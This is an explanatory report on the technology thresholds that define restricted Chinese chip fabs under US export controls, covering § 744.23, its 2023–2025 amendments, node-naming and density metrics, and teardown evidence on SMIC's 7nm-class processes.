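# The chip-technology thresholds that define restricted Chinese fabs in US export controls

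## How the October 2022 rule decides which fabs are restricted

The United States requires sellers to get a government licence before exporting many goods, programs and kinds of know-how. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces these controls in the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). Since October 2022 the EAR have required a licence for almost any US-controlled item sent to a Chinese chip plant, or fab, that makes chips past one of three technology thresholds. The main Chinese firms past those thresholds are SMIC in logic chips, CXMT in DRAM and YMTC in NAND flash. The legal test comes first because it determines what an exporter has to find out, and about which building. Whether a threshold indicates what a fab can make, in what quantity and at what cost is largely a technical question.

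### The three thresholds

Logic chips do the computing in phones, servers and AI systems. DRAM is the fast working memory that holds data while a machine is on. NAND flash keeps data when the power is off, and makers raise its capacity by stacking layers of memory cells. In the rule that took effect on 7 October 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2022) drew one line for each:

- logic chips that use a non-planar transistor architecture (the channel rises out of the wafer surface, or the gate surrounds it), or that have a "production" technology node of 16/14 nanometres or less;
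- DRAM with a "production" technology node of 18 nanometres half-pitch or less, half-pitch being half the distance between the starts of two neighbouring repeated lines on the chip;
- NAND flash with 128 layers or more.

A technology node is the nanometre label for a generation of chip manufacturing. The number no longer matches any dimension on the chip, and the 2022 rule did not define the term.

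Under the regulation, a logic chip meets the threshold if it is either non-planar or 16/14 nm or below. BIS's press release of the same day, *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), describes the threshold as non-planar logic chips of 16 nm or 14 nm or below, as if a chip had to meet both conditions. The regulation is the law, so a non-planar chip with a 22 nm label would meet the threshold even though it doesn't fit the press release's description.

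BIS gave military reasons for holding back advanced chipmaking in China. Chips with smaller features run faster, compute more efficiently and store more data, and BIS tied those gains to modelling nuclear explosions, simulating missiles, surveillance and military planning. It also pointed to China's policy of military-civil fusion, which removes barriers between civilian industry and the armed forces and so makes it hard for a supplier to tell whom a chip is for. These reasons explain much less well why the thresholds are 16/14 nm, 18 nm and 128 layers, though BIS later gave a reason for the NAND threshold. When a commenter objected that such memory is on sale everywhere, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) replied that 128 layers was meant to separate what anyone can easily buy from what raises security concerns.

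### The licence test in § 744.23

The thresholds apply through § 744.23 of the EAR, an end-use control, which means the licence requirement depends on what an item will be used for. The first test concerns the item itself and excludes almost nothing. It covers "any item subject to the EAR", including US-origin goods and some foreign-made ones. Even goods in EAR99 are covered, the residual class for items not specified on the Commerce Control List, BIS's list of sensitive items. Commenters gave screws and tubing as examples. The control also covers know-how. In *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs) for "Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items"* (2023), BIS confirmed that an exporter needs a licence even to release EAR99 technology for use in chip production at a covered fab.

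The licence requirement applies when the exporter has "knowledge", at the time of export, that the item will go to the restricted use. A signed statement from the customer helps but is not conclusive, because BIS expects exporters to weigh everything they learn in the normal course of business. BIS treats "self-blinding", the deliberate avoidance of inconvenient facts, as a separate violation. A company also needs a licence to sell a component to a foreign manufacturer if it knows that the finished product will end up in a covered fab.

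The rule also depends on where the item is used. In the 2022 wording, the item had to be for the "development" or "production" of chips at a fabrication "facility" in China that fabricates chips past a threshold. The restriction covers items used for any generation of chip if the facility also makes advanced ones. The rule sets no minimum output and does not consider cost or yield (the share of chips on a wafer that work), so a fab that makes a few 14 nm chips at a loss is treated the same as one that makes millions.

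"Facility" means a building. BIS first addressed the term in *FAQs for Advanced Computing Rule* (2022), posted three weeks after the rule. The updated version, *FAQs for Interim Final Rule* (2023), treats a company's 14 nm line and 28 nm line as separate facilities if they are in different buildings on the same campus. If a restricted and an unrestricted line share a building, the control covers the whole building. Where several buildings share an address or belong to one legal entity, exporters must do enough diligence to be sure that the item is only for unrestricted fabrication.

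An export that meets the test cannot use a licence exception, which is a standing permission in the EAR, for example for replacement parts. BIS reviews the licence application with a presumption of denial, unless the fab's owner has its headquarters in the United States or in one of the mostly allied countries that the EAR list as Country Groups A:5 and A:6. In 2022 those owners got case-by-case review, in which BIS looked at technology level, customers and compliance plans. Applications for two fabs with the same machines making the same chips could therefore have different outcomes if one fab was Chinese-owned and the other belonged to, say, a South Korean company.

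In the October 2022 rule, BIS forecast about 25 extra licence applications a year under the semiconductor parts of § 744.23, compared with 1,600 for the new controls on advanced computing chips. Twenty-five is low for a control that covers even screws. I suspect this is because few suppliers apply for a licence they expect BIS to refuse.

### Unknown nodes and US persons

An exporter often cannot find out what a Chinese fab makes. A separate provision of § 744.23 requires a licence if the exporter knows that an item will go into chip production in China but does not know whether the fab is past a threshold. This provision covers a narrower range of items, limited to goods, materials, software and technology in product groups B to E of Category 3 (electronics) of the Commerce Control List.

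Suppliers complained that a firm selling materials may have several layers of distributors between itself and the fab, and one commenter asked whether failing to confirm the node was enough to trigger the licence requirement. BIS confirmed in the October 2023 rule that it was. If a supplier knows that some of its customers make only older chips but cannot account for the rest of a shipment, it needs a licence for the whole shipment, unless it can separate out the items that will not be used to make chips in China. BIS acknowledged that this is a compliance challenge but kept the provision, adding that it will affect Chinese companies less if they are open about their capabilities. Fabs that make older chips therefore have a reason to disclose their node, and the test depends partly on information the fabs supply.

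Section 744.6 restricts what US persons can do with items outside the EAR, such as a machine built abroad with no relevant American content. A "US person" is a citizen or permanent resident, a company organised under US law (foreign branches included), or anyone physically in the United States. Since 12 October 2022, US persons have needed a licence to ship these items to a Chinese fab past one of the same three thresholds, to facilitate the shipment, or to service the items there. A parallel provision covers fabs whose node the US person does not know. BIS later explained that it was aiming at people who authorise shipments, deliver items or service them, and that the rule does not cover clerical staff who only carry out someone else's decision unless there is evidence that they knew of a violation.

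### Equipment lists, the Entity List and a spare part

Section 744.23 is easy to confuse with two other controls. The Commerce Control List covers items by their technical properties, so a deposition or etching machine that meets the listed parameters needs a licence for China whatever the customer makes with it. The Entity List names organisations, and exports to them need a licence. Section 744.23 applies to unlisted goods and unlisted buyers, so exporters have to do much of the investigation themselves. Its thresholds also affect licensing for listed equipment. Under the 2023 rule, BIS reviews applications for the newly listed machines case by case if the end-use rules would not have required a licence, which gives a legacy fab a better chance of getting one.

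In a hypothetical sale, a US firm supplies a rubber seal, classified as EAR99, as a spare part for a chipmaking machine already in operation. The buyer is a Chinese-owned company that is not on the Entity List and has a planar 28 nm line in one building and a 14 nm line in another. The item for comparison is a basic production tool classified as 3B991, which is on the Commerce Control List but generally needs no licence for China.

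| Where the item will be used | Rubber seal (EAR99) | Basic tool (3B991) |
|---|---|---|
| Building known to make only 28 nm planar chips | No licence | No licence |
| Building known to make 14 nm chips | Licence, presumption of denial | Licence, presumption of denial |
| One building with both lines | Licence, presumption of denial | Licence, presumption of denial |
| Building whose node the exporter does not know | No licence | Licence, presumption of denial |

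Every row of the table uses the same seal. In the last row, the exporter genuinely does not know whether the fab's chips meet the restricted thresholds. The seal then needs no license but the tool does, because the unknown-node provision covers only Category 3 items.

I think the seal needs a licence to go to the 14 nm building, though BIS could have made this clearer in its December 2023 FAQ. In one answer, BIS says that putting an EAR99 part into a finished item, for instance as a repair, does not meet the criteria of "production" or "development". But that answer is about a neighbouring control, § 744.23(a)(4), which covers the making of chipmaking equipment, and repairing a machine is not producing one. In the next answer, BIS requires a licence for EAR99 repair and maintenance technology when it is used for chip production at an advanced fab. BIS had also said in the October 2023 rule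 that replacement parts for working machines should be analysed under the fab test.

### What changed in 2023 and 2024

BIS rewrote the test in October 2023, effective 17 November. It combined the three thresholds into one defined term, "advanced-node integrated circuit", and added notes on how to determine a logic node and calculate a DRAM half-pitch. It also replaced "that fabricates" with "where 'production' occurs". Some companies had read "fabrication facility" as only the clean room or production floor, and BIS wanted to cover buildings where early manufacturing steps or late product engineering take place.

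BIS also excluded some sites and activities. A building where only "development" happens no longer counts, because BIS did not want to cover offices that design smartphone chips for manufacture elsewhere. Assembly, testing and packaging are excluded as long as they do not alter the chip's technology level. The status of research fabs is less clear. BIS said that a research fab can be a covered facility even if it does no volume manufacturing, yet the EAR define "development" to include prototypes and pilot production schemes. When asked about a research site that makes only prototypes and cannot do serial production, BIS did not decide the point and invited a request for an advisory opinion. A pilot line past a threshold may therefore be covered or not, depending on where BIS thinks piloting ends.

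BIS added Macau to the test in January 2023, and the October 2023 rule extended it to all of Country Group D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo, which include Russia and Belarus as well as China. For fabs with US or allied owners, BIS replaced case-by-case review with a presumption of approval, provided that no company from Macau or a D:5 country holds a majority. BIS also exempted individual Americans from the limits in § 744.6 if they work for companies from the United States or from A:5 and A:6 countries, such as Japan. Americans who work for Chinese fabs are still subject to those limits.

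Many exporters had wanted BIS to publish a list of the covered fabs. They argued that a list would save many hours of investigation, and that without one, two suppliers could reach opposite conclusions about the same customer and the more careful supplier would lose the sale. Others warned that firms would abandon lawful business out of caution. BIS replied that it generally shared the preference for naming companies on the Entity List and would add more as it identified them, but that any such list would be incomplete and exporters would still have to do their own checking. It expected guidance to reduce excess caution, as had happened with an earlier control on military end users. This seems optimistic, because whether an organisation is a military end user is at least in principle a fact about that organisation, whereas the node used in a particular building can change after the exporter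 has checked.

In April 2024 BIS published corrections, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls*, which amended § 744.23 but did not change the fab test. The test's wording is the same in BIS's December 2023 FAQ and the 2025 codified text.

The larger changes came in December 2024, with *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024). BIS added eight "red flags", circumstances that suggest an export may be headed for an improper use. One concerns a building physically connected to another where advanced-node production occurs. This addresses a weakness in the building-by-building test, which treats connected buildings as separate even though wafers can move between them. The red flag puts the exporter on notice but does not merge the two buildings into one facility. A supplier who ships to the 28 nm building without asking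 about the connected one will find it harder to plead ignorance later.

The same rule created new foreign direct product rules. These bring certain foreign-made chipmaking equipment under the EAR because its makers used US technology, software or tools, or because it contains chips that could not have been made without them. BIS can therefore restrict more supplies without changing a threshold. The rule also changed the DRAM threshold, replacing the 18 nm half-pitch test with criteria based on memory cell area, memory density and the vertical connections through the chip. Exporters had to comply with this change from 31 December 2024.

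BIS also gave exporters part of the list they had asked for. In a companion rule, it used the Entity List to name companies whose current or potential advanced-node production it wanted to impair. It marked certain entries with a "Footnote 5", which extends US jurisdiction over foreign-made goods going to those companies. The list doesn't identify individual fabs or their nodes, and BIS repeated that exporters must still check companies that aren't on it.

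*"Supercomputer," "advanced-node integrated circuits," and semiconductor manufacturing equipment end use controls* (2025), the codified section that BIS last updated on 25 February 2025, contains all these layers. It keeps the test for a known advanced fab and the unknown-node provision, but exempts shipments to Footnote 5 companies, for which exporters look to the Entity List instead. A further paragraph covers chip-design software and technology for advanced-node chips that will be produced in a D:5 country or Macau. Chinese owners still face a presumption of denial, and US and allied owners a presumption of approval. In 2023, BIS also presumed approval where a foreign product outside the licence requirement could do the same job, but the 2025 text calls for case-by-case review.

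### The CHIPS Act draws the logic line elsewhere

A second set of US rules sorts Chinese fabs by technology. Companies that take subsidies under the CHIPS Act of 2022 accept limits on expanding their chipmaking in China, and the limits are looser for "legacy" chips. The definition in the eCFR's *Legacy semiconductor* (15 CFR 231.107, as it stood in June 2026) uses the same memory thresholds as the October 2022 export rule. Memory chips that use no emerging memory technology are legacy if they are DRAM with a half-pitch greater than 18 nm or NAND with fewer than 128 layers. The 128-layer figure still matches the export rules, but the DRAM figure no longer does because BIS dropped half-pitch from its test in December 2024.

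The CHIPS Act subsidy rules count a logic chip as legacy if it belongs to the 28 nm generation or an older one, but never if it uses FinFET or other post-planar transistors. A planar logic chip at 20 or 22 nm is therefore too advanced to be legacy under those rules but not advanced enough to restrict a fab under § 744.23, although the Commerce Department administers both. The CHIPS Act definition also explains "28 nm" as a gate length of 28 nm or more in a planar transistor. The 2022 export rule gave no such physical dimension for "16/14".

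## The logic threshold: what "16/14 nanometers" measures

Only the logic threshold still depends on a nanometre label. BIS has dropped half-pitch from the DRAM test, and the NAND test counts layers. Logic labels used to match a measurable length on the chip, but they stopped doing so long before BIS wrote one into a regulation.

### How node names came apart from dimensions

A transistor is a switch. Current runs through a channel from one electrode, the source, to another, the drain, and a gate turns the current on or off. In the flat (planar) transistors that the industry used for decades, gate length was the distance between source and drain, and a shorter gate generally meant a faster switch. Engineers also tracked the half-pitch of the metal wiring.

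The journalist Samuel Moore writes in *The Node Is Nonsense* that these two lengths were roughly equal through the 1970s and 1980s, so one number could name a generation. Chipmakers typically shrank both by about 30 per cent with each new generation. Since 0.7 × 0.7 is 0.49, each transistor took up about half the area, and about twice as many fitted on the same silicon.

In the mid-1990s chipmakers began to shorten gates faster than they shrank everything else, and the 130 nm generation had 70 nm gates. Later, gates became longer than the name implied. When Intel switched to FinFETs in 2011, at what it called 22 nm, the gates were 26 nm long, the half-pitch was 40 nm and the fins were 8 nm wide. Chipmakers still made each new name about 0.7 times the previous one, going from 14 to 10 to 7 to 5. This habit led to the "16/14" label. Multiplying 22 by 0.7 gives 15.4, and the Taiwanese contract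 chipmaker TSMC sold its next process as 16 nm while Intel and Samsung sold theirs as 14 nm. Intel acknowledges that the industry stopped naming processes after physical dimensions many years ago but kept numbers that look like lengths.

IEEE's *International Roadmap for Devices and Systems* (2020), a chip-industry forecast, lists a minimum metal pitch of 36 nm for that year's leading logic chips, which makes their half-pitch 18 nm. Under the historical definition they belonged to an 18 nm generation, yet manufacturers sold them as 5 nm. If BIS had meant half-pitch when it wrote "16/14 nanometers", the most advanced logic chips of 2020 would have been too coarse to meet the node condition.

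### What the "or" does

A logic chip meets the threshold if it uses "a non-planar transistor architecture" or has a "production" node of "16/14 nanometers or less", although the Bureau of Industry and Security's October 2022 press release combined the two conditions into one. The difference matters for three kinds of process.

Some chips labeled 22 nm are non-planar. Intel announced a low-power 22 nm FinFET process in 2017 (Merritt, 2017, *Intel Unveils 10, 22nm Processes*), and a Chinese fab with a similar process would meet the threshold for restriction.

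A planar 28 nm process meets neither condition, so a fab that makes nothing else stays outside the threshold however large its output.

Suppose a fab renames its 14 nm FinFET process "20 nm" without changing its equipment. The regulation still restricts the fab, because the transistors still have fins. If both conditions had to hold, the new name might be enough to take the fab outside the restriction.

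Renaming a process could matter if its transistors are planar. Some chipmakers, including GlobalFoundries, offer fully depleted silicon-on-insulator, which keeps the transistor flat and puts a thin insulating layer beneath it. A fab that labeled such a process 14 nm would meet the threshold only because of the label, so it would have an obvious reason to choose a larger number. But the processes that TSMC, Intel, Samsung, GlobalFoundries and SMIC sold as 16 or 14 nm all use FinFETs, so they meet the threshold whatever number they carry.

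The non-planar condition is based on the transistor's physical structure. As gates grew shorter, planar transistors leaked more current when switched off. A FinFET reduces this leakage by raising the channel into a thin fin with the gate on three sides, and a gate-all-around transistor has the gate on all four. An analyst can identify either structure by cutting through a chip and examining it under an electron microscope. The condition is crude, though, because it puts a 22 nm FinFET process in the same class as a 3 nm one.

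### The roadmap table behind "technology node"

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) did not define "technology node" in 2022. Topic 32 of its *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023) describes a commenter's objection that the phrase had no consistent technical meaning and could refer to the smallest feature a machine can resolve or to various kinds of pitch. The commenter added that a fab's equipment does not determine its node either. With double patterning, a fab prints one dense layer in two passes, each carrying half the lines, so it can make smaller features with a machine intended for larger ones.

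BIS agreed and added a note saying that "technology node" refers to the "Node Range" figure in the "More Moore" white paper of the roadmap's 2016 edition. Such figures list the industry's label for each generation beside the dimensions projected in the roadmap. The two main dimensions are the metal pitch and the contacted gate pitch, which is the minimum distance from one transistor's gate to the next. The table below shows the labels and pitches from the 2020 edition and from the 2015 ground rules, the last before the edition that BIS cites.

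| Roadmap edition | Industry label | Gate pitch (nm) | Metal pitch (nm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | "16/14" | 70 | 56 |
| 2015 | "11/10" | 48 | 36 |
| 2020 | "5" | 48 | 36 |
| 2020 | "3" | 45 | 24 |

A gate pitch of 48 nm with a metal pitch of 36 nm was labeled "11/10" in 2015 and "5" in 2020. BIS at least kept its threshold from changing in this way by naming a single edition.

It did not explain how to match a real process to the figure. The 2015 ground rules gave pitches of 70 and 56 nm for "16/14", but the measured pitches are 88 and 70 nm for TSMC's 16 nm process and 78 and 67 nm for Samsung's 14 nm process. On a strict comparison, neither process would reach the generation it is named after, though Intel's 14 nm process, at 70 and 52 nm, would reach it. An exporter who compares names instead has to rely on what the fab calls its process. The reference to the roadmap therefore mostly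 sends exporters to another table that uses the same label, and the non-planar condition keeps the threshold workable.

In the 2020 edition of the roadmap, IEEE described the row of "Node Range" labels as having no connection to reality. In January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) concluded that the roadmap's version of 18 nm DRAM came from "a theoretical model" and missed chips that the industry treats as 18 nm. It adjusted the DRAM criteria to fit real products but left the logic definition tied to the roadmap.

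### Measuring density instead

The simplest alternative is to multiply the two pitches:

minimum transistor area ≈ contacted gate pitch × metal pitch

Brian Cline, an engineer at the chip-design firm Arm, told Moore that these two values are the "least common denominator" of a logic process, because every later design step adds to the area obtained by multiplying them. Paolo Gargini, who chairs the IEEE roadmap, proposed publishing both values along with the number of stacked tiers of transistors. Under his proposal, the 5 nm chips of 2020 would have been labeled G48M36T1.

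| Process | Gate pitch (nm) | Metal pitch (nm) | Product (nm²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC 16 nm | 88 | 70 | 6,160 |
| Samsung 14 nm | 78 | 67 | 5,226 |
| Intel 14 nm | 70 | 52 | 3,640 |
| Typical 7 nm, 2018 | 60 | 40 | 2,400 |
| Intel 10 nm | 54 | 36 | 1,944 |

From Intel's 14 nm process to a typical 7 nm one, the product falls by only about a third, whereas it would fall by three quarters if the names were lengths. The difference within "16/14" is larger than the one between those two processes, since TSMC's product is 1.7 times Intel's. Intel's 10 nm process is also denser by this measure than the typical 7 nm process.

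The product of the two pitches doesn't reflect the space designers save without shrinking either pitch. Logic is built from standard cells, small ready-made circuits that sit in rows. WikiChip Fuse's *IEDM 2017 + ISSCC 2018*, an analysis of Intel's 10 nm process, lists ways to shrink a cell. Designers can make it shorter by using fewer wiring tracks, or by putting the gate's electrical contact on top of the working transistor instead of beside it. They can make it narrower by leaving one idle gate between neighbouring cells, where earlier processes needed two.

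To capture these savings, Mark Bohr, in *Let’s clear up the node naming mess*, an editorial written as a senior fellow at Intel, proposed a weighted density in millions of transistors per square millimetre:

density = 0.6 × (transistors in a NAND gate ÷ its area) + 0.4 × (transistors in a scan flip-flop ÷ its area)

SemiWiki's *Leading Edge Logic* (2018) counts 4 transistors in the two-input NAND gate, one of the smallest cells in a chip, and 36 in the scan flip-flop, one of the larger cells, which stores one bit and includes circuitry for testing. The weights reflect the usual mix of small and large cells. Bohr wanted makers to report SRAM cell size separately because the share of SRAM, the on-chip memory that processors use as cache, varies so much between chips.

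Intel's figures by this formula are about 37.5 million for its 14 nm process and 100.8 million for its 10 nm process, a gain of 2.7 times. The pitch product improves by only 1.9 times over the same step, so much of the gain came from redesigning the cells. Merritt reported that Intel also estimated the 10 nm processes of TSMC and Samsung to be about half as dense as its own. Intel had a commercial interest in promoting a measure on which it led, but later measurements broadly supported its estimate, putting both rivals at around 52 million.

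A third proposal came from a group of academics and engineers that included Philip Wong of Stanford and TSMC. They described a whole computing system with three densities:

[D_L, D_M, D_C]

D_L is logic transistors per square millimetre, D_M is main-memory cells per square millimetre, and D_C is connections between logic and memory per square millimetre. Combining the best published values of the time gave [260M, 200M, 12K]. The group wanted a measure that rises with progress and has no natural end point. They did not settle how to count D_L, and the industry disagrees on this. Even with an agreed count, the triple would be an awkward test for a logic fab, because the memory usually comes from another company and the connections depend on packaging.

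None of these measures shows how fast a chip runs or how much power it draws. In the planar era, density and speed rose together. Since then, heat has limited clock speeds, and IEEE notes that designers have focused on cutting power consumption. Michael Mayberry, then Intel's chief technology officer, told Moore that no single number can capture how good a node is.

The node figure also doesn't measure yield or volume, which matter more for export controls. Two fabs can have the same node, pitches and transistor density, and print 500 chips on each wafer. If 80% of the chips work at one fab and 20% at the other, the first gets 400 good chips from a wafer and the second gets 100. The second fab has to process four times as many wafers for the same output, at roughly four times the cost per good chip. Most of the uncertainty about SMIC concerns its yield and volume.

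A label has one practical advantage: people can look it up. Fabs advertise their nodes, and a company selling seals or chemicals can at least ask about them, whereas few such companies could measure a NAND cell. Reverse-engineering firms can check a density figure, as Bohr said, but they need a finished chip, and by then the fab is already running. In the January 2025 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security defended the node as a metric that is "immediately verifiable by the foundry". That is a good argument when the foundry does the checking, but under § 744.23 the exporter is usually an outsider who depends on what the fab discloses.

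### The same line for finished chips

The January 2025 rule addressed a different problem. Foundries outside China make chips to other companies' designs, and BIS had found that some customers misstated what their chips could do to get restricted AI processors made. A foundry could not easily catch them, because performance is hard to judge from a design file and contracts may forbid the foundry to examine one.

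BIS responded by reusing the logic threshold. It defined "applicable advanced logic integrated circuits" as logic chips made at the 16/14 nm node or below, or with non-planar transistors, citing the same 2016 roadmap figure. A foundry or packaging company exporting such a chip must presume that it is a data-centre processor under 3A090.a, the Commerce Control List entry for the most powerful AI chips. Under the rule as issued, chips in that entry needed a licence for every destination.

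The exporter can rebut the presumption in three ways:

- a designer that BIS has approved or authorised attests that the chip's performance is below the controlled level;
- the foundry packages the chip itself, outside Macau and the arms-embargoed countries, and attests to its transistor count;
- a packaging company on BIS's approved list attests to the count.

The count for the finished package must be below 30 billion transistors. If the package contains no high-bandwidth memory (stacked DRAM that feeds data to AI processors), the limit rises to 35 billion for exports in 2027 and to 40 billion from 2029. The text gives no separate figure for 2028.

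An earlier warning sign had applied only to items with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory. BIS came to believe that smaller chips could exceed the performance limits too. It also worried that a customer could order a chip just under the threshold and have a packaging company combine it with others, so the new count covers all the advanced logic dies (the individual pieces of silicon) in a package.

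For each die, a foundry can estimate the number:

approximate transistor count = transistor density of the process × die area

At the 37.5 million transistors per square millimetre of Intel's 14 nm process, 30 billion transistors would need 800 mm² of silicon. Standard lithography machines can expose about 858 mm² at once, so almost any single 14 nm die would stay under the 30-billion-transistor limit. At 100 million per square millimetre, which Moore gives as typical of 7 nm, a die would reach the limit at 300 mm², well within the range of ordinary large processors. Two chips on the same side of the 16/14 nm line can therefore be treated very differently because their transistor densities differ.

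The rule does not specify which circuits a foundry should use to calculate the process density in the formula, and that choice has long been disputed. SRAM packs more tightly than logic, and Moore cites an SRAM array on TSMC's 5 nm process with the equivalent of 286 million transistors per square millimetre. At that density, a die reaches 30 billion transistors at only 105 mm². BIS accepts that the estimate may be far above the true number. In a close case, the foundry or packaging company can use design-checking software to count the transistors in the layout file.

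The industry's main complaint was that the rule was too broad. The Semiconductor Industry Association's *SIA Public Comment on January 16 IFR* (2025) asked BIS to exempt chips with fewer than 10 billion transistors, arguing that they are unlikely to be used for training AI. It also asked for exemptions for test chips and for shared prototype wafers, which typically yield a few hundred dies of each design. Manufacturers were also unsure which transistors to count. They routinely add "dummy" transistors that do no computing and only keep etching and polishing even across the chip, and the association asked BIS to state expressly that these do not count towards the 30 billion.

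## SMIC's 7nm-class chips: what a fab past the threshold can make

SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, was past the logic threshold before BIS set it. It began making 14 nm FinFET chips in volume in late 2019. By the summer of 2022, a few months before the October rule, it was shipping chips from a 7nm-class process, meaning one about as dense as those that other foundries sold as 7 nm. It has since introduced two denser processes. The fab test treats a building the same way whichever of these four processes it runs, so comparing the processes requires looking at the chips.

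### From 14 nm to N+3

SMIC stopped naming its processes in nanometres after 14 nm and calls the later ones N+1, N+2 and N+3. Most of what outsiders know about them comes from teardowns, in which a laboratory buys a product, slices the chip and measures it under an electron microscope.

N+1 became publicly known in July 2022, when the Canadian reverse-engineering firm TechInsights found 7nm-class features in a bitcoin-mining chip. Bitcoin-mining chips are an easy first product because they are small and repeat one simple circuit many times. The finding showed that SMIC could print 7nm-class features, but it did not show that SMIC could make a phone processor.

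It did that in 2023 with the Kirin 9000S, which the Chinese electronics company Huawei designed and SMIC made on N+2. Huawei had lost access to TSMC in late 2020. Its previous flagship chip, the Kirin 9000, was made on TSMC's 5 nm process, which is more advanced than N+2. Fortune (2024) reported that SMIC used American equipment to make the Kirin 9000S.

N+3 followed in late 2025 in the Kirin 9030. TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) identified the process and found it well short of TSMC's and Samsung's 5 nm processes. The most detailed public measurements come from *Is SMIC N+3’s Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A’s?* (Ahmad and Wagner, 2026), a teardown for the research firm SemiAnalysis that compared a Kirin 9030 with a budget phone chip made on N6, TSMC's improved 7 nm process.

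| Process | Gate pitch (nm) | Cell height (nm) | Tightest metal pitch (nm) | Million transistors per mm² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMIC N+2 | 63 | 252 | 40 | about 93 |
| SMIC N+3 | 57 | 228 | 32.5 | 113.4 |
| TSMC N6 | 57 | 240 | 40 | 107.7 |

The N+2 pitches follow from the percentage changes that Ahmad and Wagner give. The N+2 density is a rough estimate that scales the N+3 figure by gate pitch and cell height and ignores other layout changes. All three densities are close to the roughly 100 million typical of 7 nm. N+3 is nearly a fifth less dense than TSMC's 5 nm process, which reaches about 138 million.

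Wire spacing can be misleading as a measure of transistor density. N+3's tightest wires are spaced 32.5 nm apart, compared with 36 nm in Intel's current laptop processors, which use its much newer 18A process. Yet N+3 fits 38 per cent fewer transistors into the same area than the densest version of 18A. The wires being compared only connect transistors inside a single cell, and Intel can space them more loosely because it delivers power from the back of the chip.

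The Kirin 9030's transistor density does not give it matching speed or battery life. Apple's low-power core does 20 per cent more integer work than the Kirin's fastest core, while drawing 1 watt instead of 4.5. Ahmad and Wagner attribute the gap partly to SMIC's process and partly to Huawei's core designs, which are a few generations behind.

### Printing fine lines with coarse light

A lithography scanner projects a pattern through a lens onto a light-sensitive coating on the wafer. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) scanners use light with a wavelength of 13.5 nm. Only the Dutch company ASML makes them, and it is not allowed to sell them to China. SMIC uses deep ultraviolet (DUV) light at 193 nm, in immersion scanners that hold water between the lens and the wafer to sharpen the image.

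The Commerce Control List contains a formula for the finest detail that such a machine can print in one exposure:

minimum resolvable feature = 0.25 × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

Numerical aperture describes how wide a cone of light the lens can gather, and the best immersion scanners reach 1.35. The narrowest line they can print in one exposure is therefore 0.25 × 193 ÷ 1.35 ≈ 36 nm wide. With equal gaps, such lines have a pitch of 72 nm, though in practice fabs use single exposures only down to around 80 nm. Several of the Kirin 9030's middle wiring layers have pitches of 80 to 82 nm. Its tightest layer has a pitch of 32.5 nm, which is far too fine for a single exposure.

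SMIC reaches these pitches by self-aligned patterning. The scanner prints a row of ridges at a spacing it can handle easily. The fab coats the sides of each ridge with a thin film, then etches the ridge away. This leaves two walls of film in place of each ridge, which halves the pitch. Repeating the process on the new walls quarters it. Ahmad and Wagner infer that SMIC prints N+3's transistor fins at 128 nm and halves the pitch twice to reach 32 nm. The 32.5 nm wires also need two rounds, and the layers at 38 and 40 nm need one. They found no wiring on the TSMC chip that needed a second round.

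Every round adds coating, etching and cleaning. The long lines then need another pass through the scanner to cut them into separate wires, and each cut has to land on the right line. N+3's tightest wires are 21.5 to 24 nm wide, which leaves gaps of roughly 10 nm, so an alignment error of 2 nm uses up a fifth of the gap. Small losses also multiply. If each of 100 extra steps ruins 0.2 per cent of the chips, only 82 per cent survive. TechInsights analyst Rajesh Krishnamurthy, quoted by 3DTested, expects "significant yield challenges" on N+3 for this reason.

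SMIC could still make denser chips. Ahmad and Wagner sketch an N+4 process about as dense as TSMC's 5 nm, but it would require quadruple patterning for another wiring layer, and they expect the step from N+3 to N+4 to be harder than the one from N+2 to N+3.

### Measured tools and labelled fabs

BIS controls scanners by what they can do. An immersion scanner meets the resolution test in the list entry, 3B001, if its minimum resolvable feature is 45 nm or less. In effect, this limit separates scanners that use water between the lens and the wafer from dry scanners that use the same 193 nm light. Without water, numerical aperture cannot exceed 1, so the formula gives a minimum resolvable feature of at least 48 nm.

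The entry also groups scanners by overlay, the error in aligning a printed pattern with one printed earlier. One band covers scanners with an overlay of 1.50 nm or less, and another covers those above 1.50 and up to 2.4 nm. heise's *China's #2 chipmaker reportedly starts 7nm production* gives 1.5 nm as the limit for ASML's sales to China and notes that the best machines now achieve less than 1 nm. Anyone with the specification sheet can apply these tests without information about the customer.

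For a scanner in the wider band, such as one with an overlay of 2 nm, whether US rules apply again depends on the fab's node. In its October 2023 equipment rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security set the "de minimis" level for these scanners at zero. De minimis is the share of US content that a foreign-made product may contain before the EAR apply. A Dutch scanner with any controlled American part therefore comes under the EAR, but only if it is going to advanced-node production and the exporting country does not control the machine itself.

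*Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) describes the availability of ASML's NXT:1980 scanners as the weak point in the export controls. The scanners can make 7nm-class logic, and at the time ASML could still ship them to China, even to certain SMIC sites.

Buyers appear to have used this gap. Wccftech's *China’s Huawei Can Make ~750,000 Advanced AI Chips Despite US Sanctions* relays a report by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, about two Chinese firms, SiEn and Pensun, that legally bought the etching, deposition and inspection machines SMIC needed. According to CSIS's industry sources, both firms told American suppliers that they would use the equipment only for chips less advanced than 14 nm.

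China is also trying to build its own scanners. DIGITIMES's *Shanghai rises as China's lithography hub* (2026) cites reports that a Chinese immersion system has entered mass production. The evidence for dry scanners is firmer. Ma (2026), in the state-run Global Times article *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates*, relays a statement by the Shanghai toolmaker SMEE that its dry scanners have processed more than 10 million wafers on Chinese production lines. Dry scanners can print a chip's coarser layers, which frees immersion scanners for the fine ones. A domestic immersion scanner would help SMIC far more, provided its overlay is good enough for repeated patterning.

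### Wafers, yield and AI chips

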